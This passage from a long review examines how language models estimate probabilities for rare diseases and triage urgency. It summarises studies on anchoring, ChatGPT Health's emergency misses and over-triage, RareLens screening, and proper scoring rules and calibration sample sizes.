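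The reasoning model corrected this last mistake almost perfectly. Its estimates of 5% before the stress test and 11% after it imply a ratio of about 2.3. But reasoning didn't help with pneumonia, and it barely helped with the man whose urine smelled bad. That question was framed as one about a urinary tract infection. Rodman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 accepted this framing, while some of the practitioners recognized that it was misleading. Like the trip to Nigeria, the word "infection" in the question may have made one explanation seem more likely than the facts justified.

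*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a test from the same period, gives less reason to trust reasoning models. It used 750 questions that describe a patient, add a piece of information, and ask how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the choice of treatment. It scored answers by their agreement with a panel of experts. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, while o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 58.5%. The models did about as well as medical students on several of the question sets, but worse than senior residents and fully trained doctors. Liam McCoy, who worked on this kind of test, concludes that advanced models often overestimate the relevance of trivial details, according to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*. But agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, since practitioners greatly overestimated what a positive stress test means.

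### When the patient gets better

An adviser that suspects an unlikely disease should become less suspicious when the evidence weakens. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested a related ability using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At up to four points during a patient's first day, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours.

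In one experiment, researchers kept the patient's history and the model's previous estimate the same but changed the newest measurements. In the version with the worst news, the patient took 14 more breaths per minute, had less oxygen in the blood, and needed more supplemental oxygen. In the version with the best news, the same measurements changed in the opposite direction.

| Size of the change | Average rise after bad news | Average fall after good news |
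|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Large | 45.2 points | 25.6 points |

Part of the gap arises because an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. When Zeng and Zhang allowed for this, the gap reversed slightly for small changes but remained for moderate and large ones.

Some of the remaining difference could be reasonable. Blood oxygen of 97% can fall by seven points but rise by at most three, so the good news was sometimes weaker than the bad. Even equal changes in a measurement aren't necessarily equally strong evidence. Without knowing the true likelihood ratios, we can't say how much of the model's stronger reaction to bad news was a mistake.

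A second experiment is easier to interpret. The researchers showed the model the same patient data each time but changed the estimate it had supposedly given earlier. Raising this invented figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26 points, even though the figure came with no reasons and so contained no information about the patient. When the model predicted whether patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure, the average increase was 24 points. If models treat diagnoses the same way, a model that overestimates the chance of a rare disease in one conversation could keep overestimating it in the next.

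Warning the model that its earlier estimate might be wrong reduced that estimate's pull by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the model's average error. The base-rate instructions succeeded in the contextual-cue study, where playing down the added detail was always right. But some of the intensive-care patients were getting worse and others weren't, and a general instruction is much less useful when the right correction differs from patient to patient.

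These results are weak evidence about the best models. Both experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without visible reasoning. It could barely tell who would need a ventilator. When one patient would need one and another wouldn't, it gave the higher estimate to the right patient only about 54% of the time. The researchers also tried seven other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and seeing their own earlier estimates made each of them less accurate on average, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The researchers picked equal numbers of patients who did and didn't go on to need a ventilator, so the study doesn't test how models handle a very low base rate.

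Overreaction to evidence isn't limited to medicine. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven open models a series of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After three heads in four flips, for example, the estimate should be 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. The smallest models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. In a medical version, simulated patients exaggerated or played down their symptoms, and the models tended to replace the middle levels of urgency with the extremes, which can produce both false alarms and missed cases. These models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, are now old, but the result suggests that a larger model may separate the possibilities better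 and still be overconfident.

### Newer models with reasoning switched on

The Mount Sinai researchers switched reasoning off so that all the models would answer under the same conditions, which probably made the strongest ones look worse. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on artificial problems and compared GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning.

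Each problem shows a table of past cases, with up to five yes-or-no features and the outcome of each case. The model estimates the probability of the outcome in a new case. In a separate conversation, it decides whether to predict the outcome, given the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. As with the decision to treat a patient, the best choice depends on whether the probability is above a threshold. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, for example, the model should predict the outcome whenever the probability is above 10%. This setup lets the researchers separate wrong probability estimates from decisions that don't fit the estimates.

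With reasoning on, all three models made perfect decisions on the simplest problems, which had one feature or none. With five features, they made some mistakes, mostly because their probability estimates were inaccurate. The estimates may have been inaccurate partly because the problems didn't state how the features combine, so a model could reasonably assume a different rule from the one the researchers used.

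Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made substantial errors even on the simplest problems, and most of the loss came from decisions that didn't fit its own probability estimates. Even when the researchers told it the probability, it chose the action that fit that probability only 87% to 90% of the time. With reasoning, it reliably chose the action that fit.

GPT-5.5 might therefore have chosen fewer lures if it had been allowed to reason. The o1-preview results on the stress test also suggest this, but the pneumonia and urine cases show that reasoning doesn't help when a model starts from the wrong base rate. The table in the artificial problems gives all the information about how common the outcome is, whereas a model given a case with a fever and a trip has to supply the base rate itself.

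In the problems that Sun and colleagues set, the harms of a missed case and a false alarm were also much closer to equal than they are for many rare diseases. The lowest threshold for acting was 10%, while the threshold for scanning a patient with a sudden, severe headache was about 0.7%. With a threshold of 0.7%, mistaking a 0.2% chance for a 2% chance leads to the wrong decision, but an error of that size would almost never matter in these problems.

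## Do health chatbots miss emergencies and send minor complaints to the doctor?

Health chatbots make both errors, but in most recent tests they recommended too much care more often than too little. The best-known result, that ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies, comes from only four vignettes about two conditions. The rate varies widely with the model and the form of the question.

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and a chatbot does it whenever it tells someone to rest at home, book an appointment or call an ambulance. Most complaints are minor and a few are emergencies, so a triage test that includes both can show whether a chatbot misses emergencies, treats minor complaints as too urgent, or does both.

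### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a Mount Sinai team that included Nadkarni and Omar began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added measurements such as blood results. The team ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms.

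ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each vignette. Three doctors had set the correct answers using published guidelines. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table shows the other half, which had a single correct answer.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
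| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

ChatGPT Health tended to recommend a doctor too readily, but it didn't recommend the emergency department often enough. It sent none of the minor complaints to the emergency department, and most of its errors on them were one level of urgency too high. It rated 34% of minor complaints too high when it had measurements and 95% when it had only symptoms. The 95% figure is probably closer to everyday use, since few people have blood results to hand. But 31 of the 83 errors concerned a young adult with rectal bleeding, and advising that person to see a doctor is at most a minor mistake.

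The 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the other, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes had early diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health often identified the danger but then discounted it. For example, it described the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. With DKA, it missed none of the 16 cases that gave only symptoms and 5 of the 16 that included measurements. Some of those measurements were normal, which may have led it to underestimate the danger.

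In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that 960 responses aren't 960 separate tests if most of the variations make no difference. During the review, the team added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Across all six emergencies, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. That isn't a reliable estimate of how often it misses emergencies either, because it depends just as much on which six conditions the team chose. OpenAI may also have changed the model before the extra test on 27 January.

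### Six other models and the same emergencies

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the prompts resembled an exam. The chatbot had to answer with a single letter, using only the information in the message, and could not ask clarifying questions. The researchers gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, first with the original prompts and then in other formats, including one with the vignettes rewritten in everyday language and the models free to answer in their own words. The table shows how often the models rated each emergency too low.

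| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompts | Six models, original prompts | Six models, everyday language and free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| All four | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% |

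Two AI judges converted the free answers into levels. The last column gives one judge's counts for each vignette, and the total averages both.

With the original prompts, the six models missed emergencies only in the asthma vignette without measurements, and its correct answer is open to dispute. One doctor, who reviewed a sample of the answers, thought that seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours was appropriate for this patient, while the three doctors who set the correct answer disagreed. Even without this vignette, ChatGPT Health missed 18 of 48 cases (37.5%). Fraile Navarro and colleagues question the correct answers to both asthma vignettes, but with the original prompts, all six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department every time.

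The 17% and 52% aren't directly comparable, because the six models were tested only on the basic version of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man and nobody has commented on his symptoms. ChatGPT Health missed 25% of the emergencies in that version, but that was only one of four. It was also running on GPT-5 mini, according to the Mount Sinai team's log, which is a smaller model than most of the six.

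Every miss behind the 50% for free answers was a recommendation that the judges placed at 24–48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the symptoms got worse. The four-level scale has no category for same-day care. When the models had to answer the same everyday messages with a letter, the share rated too low fell to 21%. The models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

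In an earlier version of their paper, from March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that models perform better in natural conversation. They used 17 scenarios written with the help of AI, on which five models did 6.4 percentage points better with natural messages than with exam-style prompts. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free answers. On the original 60 vignettes, however, the models did worse with everyday language and free answers (78.7% correct) than with the original prompts (81.8%). The researchers now say their general claim isn't supported.

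The original study shows that ChatGPT Health repeatedly underrated one serious asthma attack in January 2026, but not that it misses half of all emergencies. The reply shows that the 52% figure doesn't apply to other models. Its researchers couldn't use ChatGPT Health in their region, so their results don't show that the service is safe. Neither study tested a real conversation, and although about 37% of the six models' free-form answers asked the patient a question, none of those questions were answered.

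### When a friend says it's nothing

Half of the original study's conditions included a remark from someone close to the patient, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, these remarks raised the share of responses that differed from the usual recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 from comparing versions of the same vignette. The odds ratio calculated from the totals is about 4.5.

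The remarks did affect the recommendations, but they did less harm than the odds ratio might suggest. Of the 32 changed recommendations that followed a remark, 30 were still acceptable. Counting another eight changes without a remark, 21 of the 40 were towards less urgent care. The changes may have gone both ways because some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance. When the correct answer was a single urgent or emergency level, ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 13.4% of cases with a remark and 17.9% of cases without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

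Other models may be easier to mislead. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran all 16 versions of the two symptom-only emergencies on two models. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient to the emergency department in 13 of 16 cases without a friend's remark, but in only 3 of 16 with one. GPT-5.2 sent the patient there every time. The six models' 17% might therefore have been higher if the test had included these remarks. A friend's opinion, like the trip to Nigeria in the previous section, can affect a model's answer more than it should.

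### OpenAI's response and later tests

OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for British doctors, that it welcomed independent research but that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continually updates the model. It had also said that the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The objection about typical use has some merit, given how much the format matters. The disclaimer is less convincing, because OpenAI also presented the service as a way to learn how urgently to see a clinician.

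Other systems have since done better on similar cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, underestimated the urgency of 12.5% of the emergencies in the same set of vignettes. For questions about breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health did worst, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

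### How one accuracy figure hides two errors

Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, of whom 50 have an emergency and 950 have a minor complaint. The counts below are invented.

| Adviser | Emergencies missed | Minor complaints sent to hospital | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 98 | 90% |
| Relaxed | 40 | 60 | 90% |
| Tells everyone to stay at home | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The first two advisers have the same accuracy, although one misses 20 times as many emergencies as the other. The third has the highest accuracy but is useless. On the vignettes with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right 66.2% of the time, rated 9.0% of cases too low and rated 24.8% too high. Its accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A different mix of minor complaints and emergencies would have changed all three percentages, even if the chatbot had behaved the same way.

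*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) found opposite patterns in two leading models. The test gives the model a patient's story in stages, and at each stage the right action is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a doctor or recommend urgent care. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to be brief, safe and practical.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
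| Chose the right action | 56.1% | 46.1% |
| Failed to recommend a doctor when the patient needed one | 5.5% | 63.7% |
| Recommended a doctor unnecessarily or too soon | 56.9% | 14.6% |
| Failed to recommend urgent care when the patient needed it | 9.8% | 37.3% |
| Recommended urgent care unnecessarily or too soon | 16.5% | 6.0% |

These models differ more than the 10-point gap in accuracy suggests. Some of the apparent misses may be artefacts of the researchers' limit of about 225 words per answer, which Hua and colleagues estimate may have affected 9% of them.

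The most common mistake across all 11 models was to give advice too early. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time with an instruction to be brief and safe, and 19.0% of the time without it. When a user asked what to do about feeling dizzy, ChatGPT-5.5 told them to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, went through the harmless causes, and only then asked what the dizziness felt like. The answer may all be correct, but a dizzy person would struggle to work out what to do next.

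### Good ranking, badly placed thresholds

Chatbots rarely miss psychiatric emergencies, but they often rate less urgent psychiatric cases as too urgent. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes with four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergency cases (5.5%) too low, and in all 23 they still recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours. In 763 of their 786 errors, they rated the case as too urgent. They correctly rated only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week.

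The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate the urgency of other cases more. All the chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order, and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between urgency levels. The researchers worked out a correction for each chatbot's levels and applied it to differently worded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. A chatbot can therefore rank two patients correctly by urgency and still set its thresholds for action in the wrong place.

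The chatbots probably perform worse in real use than these results suggest, because each message in the study contained everything needed for the decision and was typically more than 500 words long. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a rival health chatbot. The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify mistakes, since they reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies.

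ChatGPT Health also has a banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. In the Mount Sinai study, it appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it wasn't more reliable for the more serious ones.

### 10,030 hospital patients

In the largest of these tests, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) compared the urgency levels chosen by a triage tool built on GPT-5.2 with those nurses had assigned to 10,030 real emergency patients in MIMIC-IV, the hospital database described earlier. On a five-level scale, the tool chose the same level as the nurses in 57.5% of cases, a less urgent level in 13.1% and a more urgent level in 29.5%.

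The first tool rated 67% of the patients in the most urgent group too low, though nearly always by just one level. Some of these disagreements with the nurses' ratings aren't the tool's mistakes, because only the nurses could see the patients and their vital signs. A second tool, which used a statistical model and fixed yes-or-no questions, rated 29.8% of all patients too low. It gave the same urgency level every time the researchers repeated each of 40 test cases, so a consistent adviser isn't necessarily accurate.

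This test provides almost no evidence about minor complaints, because the hospital had admitted every patient in it and only 43 of the 10,030 were in the two least urgent groups. The 29.5% comes mostly from rating sick people as even sicker, which is different from sending someone with a sore throat to the doctor.

### Urgent is not the same as rare

Urgency is how soon a person needs care, and rarity is how seldom an adviser encounters the condition. They overlap because emergencies make up a small share of the questions people ask. But a severe attack of asthma, a common condition, is an emergency, while the early weakness of Pompe disease in adults, which is rare, can usually wait for an appointment.

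The same disease can also be urgent in one patient and not in another. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists two scenarios about immune thrombocytopenia, in which the immune system destroys the platelets that help blood clot. In the first, a routine blood test shows a low platelet count, and the patient should see a doctor within weeks. In the second, the patient has new spots of bleeding under the skin and bleeding from the mouth or nose, and needs care within 48 hours, possibly at once.

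An adviser can judge urgency correctly without recognising the disease. Heerschap and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 tool 20 times on each of a few simulated cases. Four of the patients had a flare-up of myasthenia gravis, a rare disease that weakens the muscles. The tool's most frequent urgency level was right for all four, but it named the disease as the main diagnosis in only 45 of 80 runs. Five other patients had thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare and dangerous clotting disorder. The tool got the urgency right for three of them and named the disorder in 6 of 100 runs. Doctors need blood tests to identify this disorder, so failing to name it matters much less than failing to send the patient to hospital.

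When a rare disease progresses slowly, correct triage advice may not lead to a prompt diagnosis. A triage test could mark "see a doctor in the next few weeks" as the correct answer for an adult with early Pompe disease, and the patient could follow that advice and still wait 12 years for a diagnosis.

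## What would calibrated behaviour on rare cases look like, and how can it be measured?

A calibrated adviser gives a rare disease a probability close to the share of similar patients who turn out to have it, and recommends steps that fit that probability. The scores researchers usually publish don't show whether an adviser does this. Some change with the share of test patients who have a rare disease, and on others, an adviser that puts every rare disease at 0% gets a nearly perfect mark.

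### How 82% becomes 1%

RareLens is a Chinese research system for rare diseases. Its screening module, RareAlert, uses what a doctor knows at a first visit (the patient's age, sex, history and physical examination) to score the risk of any rare disease from 0 to 100. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, tested it on 31,505 cases. RareAlert flagged 77.8% of the patients who had a rare disease (its sensitivity) and correctly left unflagged 93.5% of those who did not (its specificity). Of the patients it flagged, 81.8% had a rare disease (its positive predictive value).

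But about 27% of the cases in the data were rare, and the team wants doctors to use RareAlert on every patient at a first visit. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimate that only 3.5% to 5.9% of people have a rare disease. Many of them already have a diagnosis or are seeing the doctor about something else, so undiagnosed rare diseases must explain an even smaller share of first visits. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 patients if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

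| Share with a rare disease | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (the test data) | 2,116 | 604 | 473 | 82% |
| 5% | 389 | 111 | 618 | 39% |
| 1% | 78 | 22 | 644 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 649 | 1.2% |

A flag from RareAlert has a likelihood ratio of about 12 (77.8% divided by 6.5%). That is useful evidence, but a diagnosis with a 1-in-1,000 chance before the flag is still unlikely after it.

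The team set the cut-off for a flag where sensitivity plus specificity is highest, a common convention called the Youden index. Under the threshold model, this cut-off does the most good when

benefit of finding a case ÷ harm of a false alarm = share without the disease ÷ share with it

In the test data, the right-hand side is 2.7. In a practice where 1% of patients have a rare disease, it is 99, so the same threshold would suit that practice only if the benefit of finding a case were 99 times the harm of a false alarm. Most clinics would need to adjust the threshold, which Chen and colleagues say they can do to suit local resources.

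It is also unclear which model produced these results. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same module, gives identical figures for a model one-eighth the size, tested on data in which 24% of cases were rare. At that rate, the positive predictive value would have been about 79%. The published figures fit the later data set but not the earlier one, so at least one of the papers probably misdescribes its test.

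### Recognising the disease or the source

A model can also do well on a test by recognising where a case came from. Chen and colleagues built their data set, RarelensBench, from 267,369 published case reports, which they found by searching for the names of rare diseases, and 161,734 hospital records from MIMIC-IV. After a quality filter, 157,525 cases remained. The team labelled each case as rare or common from its final diagnosis, so both sources could supply both kinds. But because of the search method, the rare cases probably came more often from journal articles and the common ones more often from hospital records.

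Suppose 80% of the rare cases and 10% of the common ones were case reports. A program that only distinguished journal articles from hospital records, and labelled the articles rare, would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, close to RareAlert's results, without using any medical information. A language model rewrote all the cases into the same set of fields, which removes some differences in style but can't restore the uninteresting details left out of a case report.

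If we pick one rare and one common case at random, RareAlert gives the rare one the higher score 91.7% of the time. GPT-5, which never trained on RarelensBench, does so 90.5% of the time, so RareAlert can't have gained much from learning to tell case reports from hospital records during training. But GPT-5's training data may include some of the case reports, and any model might infer from the style of a case report that the case is unusual. Computing sensitivity and specificity separately for the case reports and the hospital records would show how much this matters.

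### Moving a probability to another population

If an adviser's probabilities are right for one population, a simple correction adapts them to another:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new population ÷ odds of disease in the old one)

Suppose RareAlert's scores were calibrated on its test data, and a patient scores 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The overall odds of a rare disease are 0.37 in the test data and 0.0101 in a practice where 1% of patients have one. Adjusting the patient's odds for that practice gives 4 × 0.0101 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.11, which is a probability of 10%. The same score would mean 36% where 5% of patients have a rare disease and about 1% where 0.1% do. Logit adjustment uses the same arithmetic to remove the effect of training frequencies from a classifier's scores.

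The correction assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both places, and that patients without it do too. That is doubtful here. Case reports tend to describe patients with striking symptoms, so RareAlert might miss more of the vague early cases a family doctor sees. Patients without a rare disease also differ, because somebody with a cold is much less ill than somebody in hospital. Chen and colleagues recommend recalibrating the system at each site, which would deal with both problems if the site had enough confirmed diagnoses.

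The *RareAlert* paper also shows why a score out of 100 may not be a probability. Ten language models, the newest from 2025, scored every case from 0 (no risk of a rare disease) to 100 (certainty). When the ten models' scores are pooled, those between 75 and 80 make up 26.0% of the scores for patients with a rare disease and 26.0% of the scores for patients without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. A score in that range sounds alarming but doesn't change the probability that a patient has a rare disease, which stays at 24% in that data set and at 1% in a practice where 1% of patients have one.

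Individual models may have done better than the pooled figures suggest, since each used the scale differently. But the most common scores for patients without a rare disease were 75–80 and 65–70. Anyone who read those scores as percentages would think that most of these patients probably had a rare disease.

### Why 0% can look like an excellent forecast

Researchers often score probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A common alternative is the logarithmic score, the same penalty used to train language models. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules, which means that no forecast does better on average than the true probability.

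Scoring rules differ greatly in how they penalise wrong forecasts of rare events. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 patients have a disease, and an adviser gives all 10,000 the same probability of having it. The table shows the total penalty.

| Probability given to everyone | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.80 | 146 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 9.99 | 79 |
| 0.0001% | 10.00 | 138 |
| 0% | 10.00 | Infinite |

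The Brier score rates an adviser that rules the disease out completely almost as highly as one that gives the right probability, and higher than one that says 1%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for any event with a probability below 50%, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0% above every forecast more than twice the true probability. The paper's example also uses 0.1%, which is close to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila in Italy in the days before one struck. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a less extreme example, in which the score ranks 0% above 25% for an event that happens 10% of the time.

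The logarithmic score fixes this by giving an infinite penalty to any forecast of 0% that turns out wrong. That can be awkward, because a single careless zero outweighs thousands of good forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that uses logarithmic scores for people and AI systems, rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability on the allowed range. It acknowledges that bots therefore avoid the penalty for their worst forecasts.

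The logarithmic score also has a less obvious weakness. In the table, an adviser that gives the disease a probability of one in a million, a thousand times too low, scores slightly better than one that says 1%, which is ten times too high. The overestimate scores worse because it adds a small penalty for each of the 9,990 people without the disease. Neither score accounts for the harm each error does, so researchers also need to count missed cases and false alarms at the thresholds where patients or doctors would act. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper scores for tiny probabilities. These scores were designed for a different problem, estimating how often a model will produce a particular harmful output, where probabilities can be as low as one in a billion.

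Brier scores from different populations aren't comparable either, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns. An adviser that told everyone the base rate would score about 0.198 on RarelensBench and 0.001 in a population where 1 in 1,000 has the disease. The second score looks 200 times better, but the adviser can't tell higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones in either population.

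### How many patients a test needs

To test calibration, researchers usually sort forecasts into ten bands of equal width and average the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, a measure called expected calibration error. For rare diseases, nearly every forecast falls into the lowest band, from 0% to 10%. An adviser that said 5% when the true rate was 0.1% would have an error of only 4.9 percentage points, although its estimate was 50 times too high. Bands that grow tenfold (0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and so on) would reveal the mistake.

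To test whether patients in one of these bands have a 0.1% or a 1% chance of disease, researchers could follow 473 of them and conclude that the chance is 0.1% if at most one has the disease, and 1% if two or more do. This rule is wrong 5% of the time if the true figure is 1%, and 8% of the time if it is 0.1%. Choosing the figure with the better logarithmic score would always give the same answer. Finding no cases in a much smaller group is only weak evidence for the 0.1% figure, since a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none when the true rate is 1%.

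The number of patients needed grows quickly as diseases get rarer and errors get smaller. Telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 patients, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes roughly 13,000. Samples this large are feasible with the records of a large health system, but many studies use only 20 to 100 vignettes.

Researchers can save effort by including extra patients with the disease and then correcting for its true prevalence. This helps them measure sensitivity, but they still need many people without the disease to measure a low rate of false alarms. If an adviser wrongly suggests a disease to 1 in 1,000 healthy people, a test with 200 healthy people will probably find no false alarms.

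Measuring calibration also requires finding out who had the disease. Doctors seldom order the decisive test for a patient with a 0.1% chance of having it, so undiagnosed cases count as healthy and low estimates look more accurate than they are. Following patients for several years would catch many of these cases, and testing a random sample would catch more. Adults with Pompe disease wait a median of 12 years for a diagnosis, so a one-year follow-up would miss most of them.

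### Calibrated on average, wrong for everyone

An adviser can be calibrated overall but wrong about every group of patients. Suppose half its patients come from family practices, where 0.1% have a certain disease, and half from a specialist clinic, where 1.9% do. If the adviser gives every patient a 1% chance of having the disease, its estimate matches the overall rate. But that estimate is ten times the true rate for the first group and about half the true rate for the second.

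Pooling forecasts for different diseases can hide errors. A model might overestimate the probability of ALS and underestimate that of an obscure genetic disease. If researchers put all its 0.1% forecasts together, the two errors could cancel out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, makes the related point that a guarantee can hold on average without ensuring reliable coverage during rare, extreme events.

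Researchers can check calibration separately by disease, age group and type of clinic, but they have to choose the groups where a wrong probability would change what somebody does. With 10 diseases, 5 age groups and 2 types of clinic, there are 100 groups, and at 473 patients each the test would need 47,300 patients. For muscle twitches, it would be sensible to group patients by age and whether they have weakness.

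### Ranks, words and probabilities

Most of the diagnostic studies score ranked lists, which don't show how probable each diagnosis is. The top diagnosis may have a 95% chance of being right, or only a 15% chance if the other 85% is spread over many alternatives. A serious disease in third place might warrant a scan today or no action, depending on its probability.

A ranked list of diagnoses leaves out how likely each one is, as results from RareLens's diagnostic module show. With the information from a first visit, the module ranked the right disease first in 65.5% of cases, in the top three in 75.9% and in the top five in 79.6%. On average, a disease in second or third place was right about 5% of the time and one in fourth or fifth place about 2% of the time. In a fifth of cases, the right disease wasn't in the top five. These averages apply only to groups in which every patient has a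 rare disease, and they don't show which first-place answers are less reliable. The models behind the module also gave each candidate a confidence score from 0 to 10, but such scores need to be checked against outcomes before anyone treats them as probabilities, as OpenAI acknowledged about the scores in the Boston study.

Words such as "unlikely" can mislead patients about a risk. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities to such expressions than people do, and that using a larger model or asking for an explanation doesn't reliably correct this. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and the patient takes it to mean 10%, the patient will underestimate the danger even though the model's estimate was right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which tested nine models including GPT-5.4, found that models use such words consistently but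 don't match them well to the risks. A figure such as "about 1 in 1,000" avoids these misunderstandings, and researchers can check whether it is accurate.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model's calibrated probabilities are of limited use if its advice doesn't follow them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' decisions match their stated probabilities on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had the condition, then gave it the same facts in a separate conversation and let it diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 sampled patients per task, with five repetitions.

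The researchers didn't need to know how the model weighed a missed case against a false alarm. They reasoned that if the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient, its decision shouldn't give any further clue to whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 50 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. If the ones it decides to diagnose turn out to have the disease more often than the others, its decisions reflect information missing from the 30% estimate.

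That happened in all 16 combinations of task and model setting, but the discrepancy was usually small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction was largest for heart disease, averaging 16% across the models. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the discrepancy.

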